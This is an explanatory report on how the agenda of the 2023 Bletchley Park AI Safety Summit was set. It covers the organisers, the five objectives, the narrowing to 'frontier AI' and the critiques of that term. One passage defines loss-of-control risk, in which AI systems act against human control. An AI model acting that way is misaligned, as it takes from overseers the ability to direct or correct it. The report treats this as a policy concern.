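# How the agenda of the 2023 AI Safety Summit came to centre on misuse and loss of control

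## Who set the agenda, and what they had to decide

The AI Safety Summit, the first of its kind, was an international meeting about the dangers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The British government hosted it on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Ministers, company heads, academics and civil society groups attended, and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a joint statement called the Bletchley Declaration.

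The meeting was also small. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the short introduction that served as the summit's scope document, limited attendance to around 100 participants to keep the discussion focused. By 2023, people's worries about AI ranged from biased algorithms to human extinction. A meeting of that size could not cover them all in two days, so someone had to choose which ones to discuss.

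### The people and the Taskforce

Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, had the most at stake in the summit. Gill's Institute for Government commentary, *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, called the invitation to world leaders "a big play by the prime minister". In May 2023 Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, then the three leading AI laboratories, in Downing Street. According to the official account, quoted by a commenter under the forum post *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to existential threats. A TIME article reprinted by Magzter cites two people with knowledge of the meeting, who said that after polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why all three had signed a statement comparing the danger of AI with that of pandemics and nuclear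 war. He also invited them to the summit.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) organised the summit. Michelle Donelan ran the department from February 2023 to July 2024, except for a period of leave that her official UK government biography, *The Rt Hon Michelle Donelan*, dates from 28 April to 20 July 2023. Chloe Smith stood in for her, so Smith was Technology Secretary when Sunak announced the summit. Donelan had returned by September, when she opened formal talks with other countries, and she chaired the ministers' session on the summit's second day.

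On 10 August the government appointed two Prime Minister's Representatives, the diplomat Jonathan Black and the businessman Matt Clifford, to prepare the summit with other governments and with companies. According to the UK government's *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced*, Black had been Britain's "sherpa" (chief negotiator) at the G7 and G20 and a Deputy National Security Adviser, and was now a fellow at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government. Clifford ran Entrepreneur First, which invests in technology start-ups, and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that funds research.

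Clifford was already involved before his August appointment. TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024) credits him with helping to design the government's AI taskforce that spring. ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* reports complaints that he had a conflict of interest because he invests in AI companies. Those complaints arose after the summit, over his views on copyright rather than his preparations for the summit.

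Emran Mian, DSIT's director general for digital technologies and telecoms, was the senior civil servant. He and Clifford answered MPs' questions on 8 November, six days after the summit closed. The transcript, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), is a rare long account of how the organisers saw their work, though both men had an interest in defending the summit.

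The Frontier AI Taskforce was the government's own team for testing advanced models. Ministers committed £100 million to it in April 2023, when it was called the Foundation Model Taskforce, and made Ian Hogarth its chair in June. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. He reported directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and agreed to give up personal holdings in companies building foundation models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*.

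In the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 7 September along with the taskforce's new name, Hogarth wrote that DSIT had employed one frontier AI researcher when he arrived. Eleven weeks later, by his count, his team had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI research. His advisory board initially had seven members. Three worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, who specialised in making AI systems act as people intend. The others were a senior doctor and Clifford, who was vice-chair.

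The board's membership shows which kinds of expertise were most readily available to officials while they were settling the summit's scope. It does not prove that misuse came onto the agenda from the security officials and loss of control from the researchers, and the Taskforce also brought in two people from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop tests of AI's social effects. After the summit the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025.

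With this many people involved, outsiders could not tell who was running the summit. On the day of the August appointments, the law firm Akin Gump wrote in *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) that it was still unclear who in government was in charge, what the summit was supposed to produce, how it would fit with other countries' work, and whether civil society and China would attend. The summit did not yet have a confirmed date.

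### What the technology could do

A foundation model is an AI model that developers train on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude are examples. "Frontier AI", the summit's term, meant roughly the most capable of these. Narrow AI does one task or a small set of tasks. Ditchley (2024) gives the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the structures of proteins extremely well.

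In mid-2023 the best-known frontier model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes the model's results on exams written for people. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated American bar exam, compared with 213 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It also got 86.4% on a multiple-choice test spanning 57 subjects and solved 67% of a standard set of short programming problems. It could take images as well as text. But it solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from the coding site Leetcode, made up facts, and made reasoning errors.

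OpenAI's most famous claim about GPT-4 was that its bar exam score put it in the top 10% of test-takers. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez that placed it lower, at the 68th percentile of people sitting the exam in July and the 45th percentile of qualified lawyers. On the written papers alone, it was at the 15th percentile of qualified lawyers. GPT-4 was still a remarkable general-purpose system, but ministers could have read newspaper reports that overstated its legal ability.

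Officials were more worried about future models than about GPT-4. Clifford told MPs that the risk from existing models was relatively low, but he was concerned about those expected in 2024. He said GPT-4 was rumoured to have cost $60 million to train, and he expected investment in its successors to be 10 to 100 times as high. More spending reliably produced more capable models, but neither governments nor developers could predict which capabilities would appear.

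OpenAI's report supports about half of this. Before training finished, the company accurately predicted GPT-4's overall accuracy at guessing the next word and its success rate on part of the programming test, using models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less. It also acknowledged that certain capabilities remained hard to predict. It withheld the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. A government that wanted to know what future models would be able to do would have to ask the companies or test the models itself.

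The summit divided the risks it considered into two categories, misuse and loss of control. Misuse risk is the risk that a person or group uses AI to do deliberate harm, for instance in a cyber or biological attack. Loss of control risk, which can arise without anyone intending harm, is the risk that people can no longer direct or correct advanced AI systems, either because they have handed over too many decisions or because the systems act against human control.

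Alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, is supposed to guard against loss of control, but definitions seem to differ on whose intentions count. When the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Clifford to define safety, he talked about whether a system's actions match the intentions of its user. The scope document refers to "our values and intentions", which presumably means society's. A user's intentions can conflict badly with society's. A model that faithfully helps a terrorist is aligned in Clifford's sense, but it is also clearly being misused.

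### Rules and forums already in place

Britain already had a policy on AI when planning for the summit began. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy) dated 29 March, left AI to the regulators that already existed. Each would apply five shared principles within its own field:

- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
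- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

The government planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. It expected to require regulators by law to have regard to the principles later, unless the voluntary version worked well enough.

The white paper's central idea was to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Donelan's foreword says that a chatbot summarising a long article poses very different risks from the same chatbot giving medical advice. This approach works well for a product with a known purpose but less well for a foundation model, which has no single purpose and may be dangerous before there is a product for any regulator to examine.

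In the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written statement of 19 September, ministers acknowledged growing concern about frontier AI and foundation models and promised to convene other nations on "these particular risks". Mian told MPs in November that regulators could deal with harms from AI in use, and that the gap was "on the safety side". But the committee had recommended a narrowly focused AI bill, and one of its members, Tracey Crouch, complained that the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, had not included one.

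The white paper's approach has lasted. In 2024, the UK government again declined to rush into legislation, though it set out first thoughts on binding requirements for developers of the most advanced systems (*UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*). *United Kingdom*, a later guide by the law firm Ashurst, still describes regulation by sector as the default, with changes to the law awaited.

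Abroad, the field was crowded. When the UK government published its ambitions for the summit on 4 September, it named the bodies already working on AI:

- The G7 group of large democracies had discussed a shared approach at its Hiroshima summit in May, and was pursuing it through what became the Hiroshima AI Process.
- The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had its own work on AI. The Global Partnership on AI, a body devoted to the subject, had close ties to it.
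- The Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation, was at work on AI too.
- At the United Nations, Britain had arranged for its Foreign Secretary to convene the Security Council's first briefing on AI in July.

The list also included the G20 and the bodies that write technical standards. Clifford acknowledged to MPs that AI was already part of international debate, but said nobody had yet put AI safety at the centre of it.

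### From announcement to summit

The agenda took shape in under five months.

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 June | Sunak announces the summit |
| 10 August | The government appoints Clifford and Black |
| 4 September | The government publishes five objectives and opens formal talks |
| 25 September | The scope document sets the summit's limits |
| 16 October | The government publishes the programme |
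| 25 October | The discussion papers on capabilities and risks appear |
| 1 and 2 November | The summit meets at Bletchley Park |

The government published its choice of risks in a scope document a month before it published the papers describing them. It also held four preparatory workshops after the scope document came out, between 11 and 25 October, with the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, the trade body techUK and finally the Royal Society. Officials had talked to people before then, and Donelan had met civil society groups at the end of August. But anyone who wanted to argue in public about the summit's limits had to respond to a document that was already published.

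Almost nothing about the agenda was settled in June. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the UK government's press release of 7 June, promised a meeting on "the risks of AI, including frontier systems", which could cover practically any system or harm. Officials first had to decide which systems to discuss. Keeping to the newest general-purpose models would make the discussion manageable. But a specialised biology tool might be more useful than any chatbot to someone trying to make a poison, so there was a case for including some narrow AI.

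Limiting the summit to frontier AI would still leave officials with many risks to consider. OpenAI's own list of concerns about GPT-4 alone included bias, disinformation, over-reliance, privacy, cybersecurity and proliferation. If officials wanted a shorter list, they would have to explain why the harms they left out belonged with domestic regulators or other international forums.

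## The five objectives of 4 September 2023

Almost three months after Sunak announced the summit, his government explained what it was for. On 4 September 2023 the UK government published five objectives:

1. a "shared understanding" of the risks from frontier AI, and of why governments needed to act on them
2. a "forward process" for international collaboration on frontier AI safety, including ways to support national and international frameworks
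3. "appropriate measures which individual organisations should take to increase frontier AI safety"
4. "areas for potential collaboration on AI safety research", including tests of what models can do and new standards to support governance
5. a showcase of how developing AI safely "will enable AI to be used for good globally"

The first objective was to get ministers from very different countries to agree that the most advanced models were risky enough to need action, and to describe the risks in roughly the same way. This was difficult. Clifford later told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that even the meaning of "frontier AI" had been contentious before the process started.

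The second objective was a forward process, meaning an arrangement for carrying on after the summit, such as more summits or a joint report. It had to fit around the work that the G7, the OECD and the UN were already doing.

In the third objective, "individual organisations" mostly meant the companies building the models. The government promised further discussions on how to "operationalise risk-mitigation measures" at these companies, meaning how to get them to adopt specific safety practices.

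The fourth objective depended heavily on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Clifford told MPs that testers want to know, for example, whether someone could use a model to carry out a large cyber-attack or to plan a biological attack from start to finish. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, mostly in-house. Clifford thought this was responsible but saw two problems with relying on it: companies don't know enough about the worst biological and cyber threats to test for them properly, and OpenAI, which had no significant competitor at the time, would now be under commercial pressure to release its next model early. Shared standards would help because two countries could otherwise test the same model and disagree about whether it was safe.

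Only the fifth objective was about benefits. The government mentioned lifesaving medical technology, safer transport, faster drug discovery and up to $7 trillion of economic growth over ten years.

### Who chose them

The government's only explanation was that the objectives built on "initial stakeholder consultation and evidence-gathering", and it did not say what the evidence was. The only consultation meeting it mentioned was Donelan's roundtable with civil society groups the week before. A meeting that late could have changed a phrase or two but is unlikely to have produced the list.

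There is little sign that ministers consulted civil society about the summit before then. When an MP asked DSIT in July what consultation it had held, the minister Paul Scully answered in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) by describing the consultation on the AI white paper. He said the department was taking the "same spirit" into its summit preparations, but he named no meeting about the summit itself.

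Specialists in AI policy were offering ideas by this point. Garfinkel and Heim, in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, wrote up a workshop that their research organisation, GovAI, had held without government involvement. The blog post *On the UK Summit* dates their proposals to 10 July, eight weeks before the government published its own. They grouped the possible outcomes into six categories, and five of these resemble the government's objectives:

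- Joint statements by governments and greater awareness of the risks both fit the first objective.
- New international institutions and annual summits both fit the second.
- Commitments from AI companies fit the third.

The sixth category was promoting Britain's own AI policies, an aim that host governments don't usually put in writing. GovAI's list had no equivalent of the showcase. The overlap is only weak evidence that officials borrowed from GovAI, since almost anyone planning an AI safety summit would have come up with a similar list.

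Another group, the think tank CLTR, had direct contact with officials. Its *Our work related to the UK AI Safety Summit* describes conversations with several teams in DSIT, and workshops on foundation models that CLTR ran with the research institute RAND Europe and the government's Office for AI. CLTR presents this work as help with the summit in general and does not claim credit for the objectives.

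It is doubtful that Clifford, the obvious candidate inside government, wrote the first draft, because he had only recently arrived. He told MPs on 8 November that he had joined the department ten weeks earlier, around 30 August. He told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, that he had worked on the summit for ten weeks and then spent two weeks on a handover, which suggests a start in mid-August. Either way, he had been there for less than three weeks when the objectives came out, and officials had probably done much of the work already.

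Two advisers may also have helped shape the objectives. Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits de Zoete, Sunak's adviser on AI, with leading the British approach to AI, including the summit. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* credits Rajkumar, an adviser to the Technology Secretary, with co-creating the summit, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) calls him a leading figure behind it. The two Oxford pages profile the institution's own visiting fellows, and such profiles tend to be generous. None of the three sources mentions the objectives.

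Freedom of information requests have not established who drafted the objectives. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) gives only the summit's cost to the department, £27.7 million, because the requester asked about nothing else. The Scottish Government's *Correspondence relating to the UK Government's AI safety summit* (2024) is more promising, at 188 pages, but the Scottish Government removed names and withheld some of the material under exemptions that cover frank advice and internal drafts, so it is unlikely to identify an author. Several people have taken or received credit for the summit, but none of these accounts says who drafted the objectives or describes an earlier version.

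Donelan later said, in Brookings' *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), that the government had been "really transparent to begin with about what the objectives were". It was transparent about the objectives themselves, but not about how it chose them. The government also called their publication part of an "iterative and consultative process", and most of its consultation did come later. In its summary of that work, the government counted 24 events in the run-up to the summit. But the wording of the objectives never changed. Donelan gave Parliament the same five in a written statement on 19 September, and the government reprinted them word for word when the summit closed.

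### What the wording left open

The objectives were worded so loosely that most outcomes would have met them. The government said only that they would be "progressed". They included no deadlines, numbers or named institutions, and words like "appropriate" and "potential" were open to interpretation. The government made bolder promises elsewhere, offering "practical next steps" and a roadmap for longer-term action in its announcement, and "rapid, targeted measures" on its web page for the summit.

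Outsiders had suggested much more specific aims than "appropriate measures", a phrase that committed nobody to any particular step. At GovAI's workshop, ideas for company commitments included spending a minimum share of resources on safety and pausing development if tests gave certain results. CLTR wanted companies to make more detailed and more easily verifiable versions of their voluntary promises to the White House, and governments to commit to introducing regulation by a set date, such as the end of 2024.

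Keeping the objectives vague made diplomatic sense. Formal talks with other countries were only starting that week, and a demanding text might have deterred some of them from coming. Clifford told MPs that the declaration itself had to stay "relatively high-level" so that countries with well-known differences, including China and the United States, could sign it. He also admitted that in the summer officials would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

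The objectives were also vague about which technology they covered. The first four concern safety, but only the first three use the word "frontier". The fourth refers to AI safety research in general, and the fifth simply to AI. The announcement did state that the summit would focus on the most powerful systems, a restriction that officials spelled out later in September.

None of the objectives mentions misuse or loss of control. The announcement's one example of a dangerous capability was the misuse risk that AI could spread information which "could undermine biosecurity", for instance by helping someone to make a biological weapon. It gave no example of people losing control of an AI system. In a later written answer, which Parallel Parliament reproduces, the government said that the summit would focus on risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity, including misuse by "non-state actors",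 and that the list of invitees would reflect this. Anyone relying on these two texts would have expected a summit about misuse.

At least one journalist expected a broader agenda. UKTN's *Government lays out AI Safety Summit objectives* listed the risks as cybersecurity, disinformation, job protection and bias, none of which appears in the announcement. The mistake was understandable, because "the risks posed by frontier AI" could include all of them. The objectives set out the kinds of result the government wanted from the summit, but did not specify which risks it would cover until the scope document three weeks later.

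### What the summit delivered

On 2 November, the UK government assessed its own summit in the *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The summary matches the summit's outcomes to the objectives, but it pairs the first objective with the second and the third with the fourth, which makes the results look tidier than they were.

The government cited the Bletchley Declaration and the plan for a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio as progress on the first two objectives. In the declaration, 28 countries agreed that frontier AI posed risks and that they should act together. But CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* describes it as a "statement of intent", and participants still disagreed about which risks should come first. The government also listed a "fragmented and incomplete understanding of frontier AI" as a key challenge. The need to commission a report suggests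 that governments did not yet share an understanding of the risks, so work on the first objective had only begun.

The second objective was the most clearly met. South Korea agreed to co-host a smaller, virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next full one a year later. Both countries followed through, with summits in Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue that meeting regularly helped turn early discussions into firm commitments. They are not neutral, since de Zoete is one of the main authors and Bengio also contributed.

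The summits have continued, but with less focus on safety. Clifford told MPs that South Korea and France had agreed to host on the basis that these would be AI safety summits. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and, as Velasco and colleagues describe, added topics such as the future of work, innovation and culture. According to Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, the full scientific report came out a few weeks before the Paris meeting, where US Vice President J.D. Vance signalled that the United States was shifting its focus from AI safety to AI opportunity.

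On the third objective, the government pointed to the safety policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had published on 27 October. It had encouraged them to do this, and had put out its own overview of good practice. This was useful, because outsiders could now compare what the companies said they would do. But each company had written its own policy, and the summit did not settle which measures were appropriate. It put off several of the hardest questions to later meetings:

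- Should voluntary commitments become law?
- Should developers sometimes have to prove that a model is safe before they deploy it?
- Should AI in critical infrastructure have an infallible off-switch?

The summit only made a start on this objective, too. The Labour MP Darren Jones had predicted in September that it might identify some of the main risks but would probably not reach solid agreements on what to do about them, and he was mostly right about company measures. There was more progress in Seoul, where leading companies from several regions, including China and the Middle East, committed to safety frameworks, though these commitments were also voluntary.

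The summit made more progress on the fourth objective. On 2 November a group of governments and companies agreed a plan for testing new models. The governments would develop their own capacity for testing and safety research, and the companies would support independent testing of their next models. Britain's main contribution was the new AI Safety Institute. According to Clifford, nine companies signed up, along with the G7 countries, Singapore, South Korea and Australia.

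China was not part of this agreement, and Clifford said the organisers had never intended it to be. He told ChinaTalk that Bletchley had a global layer, which they had always expected to be "thin", and a much thicker Western one. The published objectives did not indicate this division. The testing plan was also not binding, and Clifford told MPs that the companies could, in theory, "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". He also said the government had not asked for full access to model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

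The objective was only to find "areas for potential collaboration" on evaluation and standards. The summit went further on evaluation by producing a plan for testing. It did much less on standards. Participants agreed that they needed common international ones for safety but did not write any.

The main result that the government credited to the showcase objective was an £80 million programme to support responsible AI in Africa, with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others. A week later, in UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers added several British projects: £100 million for AI in the life sciences, £118 million for AI skills and a £32 million partnership for UK Biobank, a health research database.

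These may all be good projects, and they showed what AI could do for people, as the objective required. But the objective also included the claim that making AI safe is what allows people to benefit from it, and a grant for skills or a health database does little to support that claim. The showcase also does not seem to have been a priority for the organisers. When MPs asked Clifford about the summit's main accomplishments, he named the declaration, the scientific report, the testing agreement and the two future summits, but not the showcase.

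## Limiting the summit to frontier AI

When Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, frontier models were only one part of its subject. Officials narrowed the subject through small changes in wording until, by late September, it was almost entirely frontier models. Their final definition of "frontier AI" was simple but hard to apply.

### How the wording narrowed

On 7 June the UK government promised a summit on "the risks of AI, including frontier systems". Its undated web page *About the AI Safety Summit 2023* shifts the emphasis slightly, to the risks of AI "especially at the frontier of development". On 4 September the government limited the focus to risks that "the most powerful AI systems" created or made significantly worse.

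Three days later the government published a definition of frontier AI, to explain the new name of its Foundation Model Taskforce rather than for the summit. As UKTN (2023) reported, it defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to "severely threaten public safety and global security". The renamed Frontier AI Taskforce wrote in its progress report, for example, that a system approaching human skill at writing software could increase cyber threats, and that one that got better at modelling biology could increase biological threats.

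The scope document of 25 September defined frontier AI for the summit as highly capable general-purpose models that could perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's ...". The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit*, an earlier copy of the scope document, has the same definition as the version of 31 October, so the October consultation did not change it.

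This definition leaves out danger. It is based on how a model compares with the best ones available, whereas the Taskforce's was based on whether a model could do severe harm. The UK government did not explain the change in the scope document, where it wrote only that it was building on definitions that civil society groups and companies already used.

There was a practical case for the summit's definition of frontier AI, though. In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) had proposed a definition based on danger, but acknowledged its main weakness, which is that someone has to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. Some of its authors preferred to define frontier AI as work that advances general capabilities, which is closer to what the summit did.

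### A line that moves

The summit's definition of frontier AI is relative, because which models count as "today's most advanced models" changes whenever a company releases a better one. GPT-4 qualified in autumn 2023 because no available model was clearly ahead of it. It no longer qualifies, even though its capabilities have not declined.

The government also named no test for a match, and gave no margin by which a model could trail the leader and still count. It said it was working to identify where the frontier was. In the meantime, it seems to have taken "match" to mean something like "in the leading group". Its main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, listed the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples, even though the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which had scored far below GPT-4 on the bar exam.

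The definition also doesn't depend on a particular technology. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* notes that in October 2023 the definition mostly covered very large neural networks built on the transformer, the design behind current language models. A completely different kind of system could qualify later.

This flexibility was convenient for a summit because officials did not have to prove that any existing model was dangerous or rewrite the definition for the next meeting. The drawback is that a model can fall outside the definition when a competitor releases a better one, even though the older model is no safer than before.

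### What was in and what was out

The scope document included a diagram, which the government printed again in the discussion paper. It divided AI systems into four kinds:

| | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI | Frontier AI, such as cutting-edge language models | Foundation models behind the frontier |
| Narrow AI | Narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering | Low-risk narrow systems |

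The UK government included some narrow AI in the summit's scope because, it said, nobody could know "how narrow or general the riskiest AI systems of the future will be". A general model might also use narrow ones as tools. For example, a language model could operate a specialised biology program for someone not trained to use it.

The diagram includes narrow systems if they are dangerous, but general-purpose models only if they are among the most capable. A dangerous foundation model behind the frontier is therefore out of scope, while an equally dangerous narrow tool is in scope. Officials probably assumed that less capable general-purpose models were also safer. That was reasonable in 2023, when Clifford thought that even the best models posed relatively little risk, but it becomes less reasonable as the models behind the frontier improve.

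Four examples show how the diagram works in practice.

GPT-4 was clearly within the summit's scope because it was general-purpose and at the frontier. But it might have failed the Taskforce's test. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in July that no broadly capable model yet appeared to have sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and that it would be prudent to assume the next generation could.

A biological design tool is a system trained on biological data to help design proteins or other biological agents. Because it is narrow, whether it falls within the summit's scope depends on how dangerous it is, which can be hard to tell in advance. Anderljung and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Before the experiment, many people would presumably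 have classed this system as low-risk.

A CV-screening program is narrow AI, so it falls outside the summit's scope. "Low-risk" here can only mean a low risk of catastrophe, because a biased program can unfairly reject thousands of applicants. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. The scope is less clear if an employer builds the program on GPT-4, because the underlying model is then in scope, but the government wanted to leave regulators to deal with the use that harms people.

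A small open model such as Alpaca falls outside the summit's scope because it is a foundation model behind the frontier. Stanford researchers made Alpaca in March 2023 for less than $600, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA, which means they trained it further on a small, specialised set of data. They later took Alpaca offline over cost and safety concerns, but left the code and documentation available.

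I would be a mistake to treat such models as harmless just because they are small.

Anyone with a copy of an openly released model can fine-tune it, and the developer cannot take the model back. Clifford told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that most fine-tuning would be benign but some would be malign. Anderljung and colleagues would count a foundation model as frontier AI if fine-tuning could make it severely dangerous in even one field, whereas the summit's definition would include it only if it at least matched the most advanced models.

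Unlike the diagram, the UK government's discussion paper excluded powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, the game-playing AlphaGo and the image generator DALL·E 3, citing its limited focus. Its glossary defined biological design tools, but the paper gave participants no account of narrow AI comparable to its account of language models. After the summit, CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* described the event's scope as the safety of foundation models at the research frontier, with no mention of narrow AI.

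### Where the term came from

On 16 October Jack Stilgoe, a prominent advocate of responsible AI, complained that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". His evidence was that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI", but OpenAI didn't invent the phrase. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post, found it in news reports from 2018, several of them Chinese. In March of that year China's science minister talked about training experts to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues", by which he just meant advanced research.

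The term's link with danger is more recent. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, replied to Stilgoe that the first proper definition of frontier AI he could find was in the paper by Anderljung and colleagues, and that most of its authors did not work for OpenAI. Only 4 of the 24 list OpenAI as an affiliation, but two of the six lead authors worked there and a third worked at Google DeepMind. Another lead author came from CLTR, the think tank that advised officials before the summit.

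These authors wanted governments to regulate frontier models, and gave three reasons why such models needed rules of their own:

- Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, and developers may not notice them.
- Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is in use.
- Models spread quickly, because companies release them openly, competitors reproduce them or thieves steal them.

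Rules for particular industries, such as hospitals or banking, would not solve these problems because they would not cover a criminal who downloads a model. The paper proposed safety standards, registration of frontier projects and possibly licences. These proposals challenged the British white paper, which relied on regulating how people use AI.

On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum and offered their own definition. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large-scale models that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Taken literally, this makes little sense because it excludes every existing model. It would also have disqualified the Forum's own members, who were required to develop and deploy frontier models.

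British officials fixed this by writing "match or exceed". Otherwise their definition closely follows the one that the Forum's four AI companies had published two months earlier. Both include the words "can perform a wide variety of tasks", and neither mentions danger. Stilgoe was wrong about who coined the term, but he could have made a stronger argument from the similarity between the definitions.

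The similarity shows where the wording probably came from, but it doesn't show who decided to limit the summit. The Forum wanted to influence policy, and Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...*, suggested that it might be the first true AI lobby. However, officials may simply have borrowed a convenient phrase.

### Why only the newest models

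Clifford argued for the limit mainly because he worried about the models due in 2024, which would be more capable than GPT-4 in ways that nobody could predict. He told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that by default a very broad range of people would be able to use them, including some who wished others harm. He therefore wanted governments to prepare before the models arrived, and called the summer of 2023 "the calm before the storm". The term "frontier AI" had been disputed earlier, and Clifford also counted the first shared statement of what it meant among the Bletchley Declaration's achievements.

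The case for focusing on frontier AI depends mostly on the claim that nobody could predict the new capabilities, and Anderljung and colleagues offer some evidence for it. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers use more computing power, but particular abilities can improve suddenly. Researchers have seen this with unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi and modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock). Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers dispute how to interpret these jumps.

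Developers can miss some of a model's abilities and flaws before release. Users discovered that models solve problems better when told to reason step by step. One user found that the meaningless string "solidgoldmagikarp" made GPT-3 malfunction, years after OpenAI had first deployed it. Neither discovery was dangerous.

Clifford also thought existing regulators could handle most AI outside the frontier. In his view, except for general-purpose AI, the technology mostly changed the scale of existing problems rather than creating new kinds. A faked picture of an MP, for example, is the same offence whether someone makes it with photo-editing software or AI, so regulators might need more staff and skills but not new powers.

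These are good reasons to pay special attention to new models, where an unfamiliar danger is likely to appear first, but weaker reasons to leave out the models just behind them. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. The UK government, in its annex on future risks, expected open-source models to keep improving behind the frontier. A dangerous capability could therefore fall outside the summit's definition at about the time it became freely available for download.

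The usual reply is that governments would by then have had a year or two to prepare. That helps only if they use the time and someone remains responsible for the older models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a forum post, sensibly argues that "frontier AI" is a very helpful term for the most advanced current models, but that AI governance should not cover only those.

Clifford seems to have had a slightly broader group in mind. He hoped the summit's testing agreement would eventually include anyone close enough to the frontier to be training a system whose capabilities were still unknown. That criterion would have made a better definition than the official one, because it includes the reason for concern.

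### Objections to the term

Some critics object to the word "frontier" itself. Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) calls for rejecting the term as harmful. Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) connects it with the land grabs and gold rushes of American history, which people took as permission for imperialism and exploitation. The worry is that companies will likewise treat AI as territory that belongs to whoever gets there first.

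The UK government's own wording lends this some support. In the scope document's glossary, it described frontier AI as being at the cutting edge and "therefore offering the most opportunities" before it mentioned any risks. That is a flattering way to introduce systems whose risks the summit was meant to address. However, even if "frontier" is a bad metaphor, that does not show that officials chose the wrong systems to discuss, since they could have called them "the most advanced general-purpose models" and held the same meeting.

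The vagueness of the term "frontier AI" is a more practical problem. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, finds that people often use "foundation model", "generative AI" and "frontier AI" interchangeably. This causes confusion at a summit, and in a law it could leave a company unsure whether it had to comply.

The most serious criticism of limiting the summit to frontier AI is that it favoured large companies. AlgoSoc (2023) said the summit looked increasingly like "safety washing", and called the assumptions behind the frontier agenda faulty and dangerous. CSIS reports that many in civil society saw the narrow scope as a takeover of AI safety by powerful corporate interests.

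One argument is that if only frontier developers can afford to comply with safety rules, the rules will protect them from competition. Clifford rejected this when he spoke to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. He argued that anyone building something unusually powerful should face extra scrutiny, and that the summit had asked large corporations, not small businesses, to open their models to testing. A small firm that builds a product on someone else's model benefits if the developer has already made the model safe.

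This answer is fairly convincing for 2023, because the summit created no licences and its definition of frontier AI did not cover small developers. It would be less convincing if testing became compulsory and new companies had to pay for it just as they caught up with the leaders. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that licensing could centralise power in the companies that held licences.

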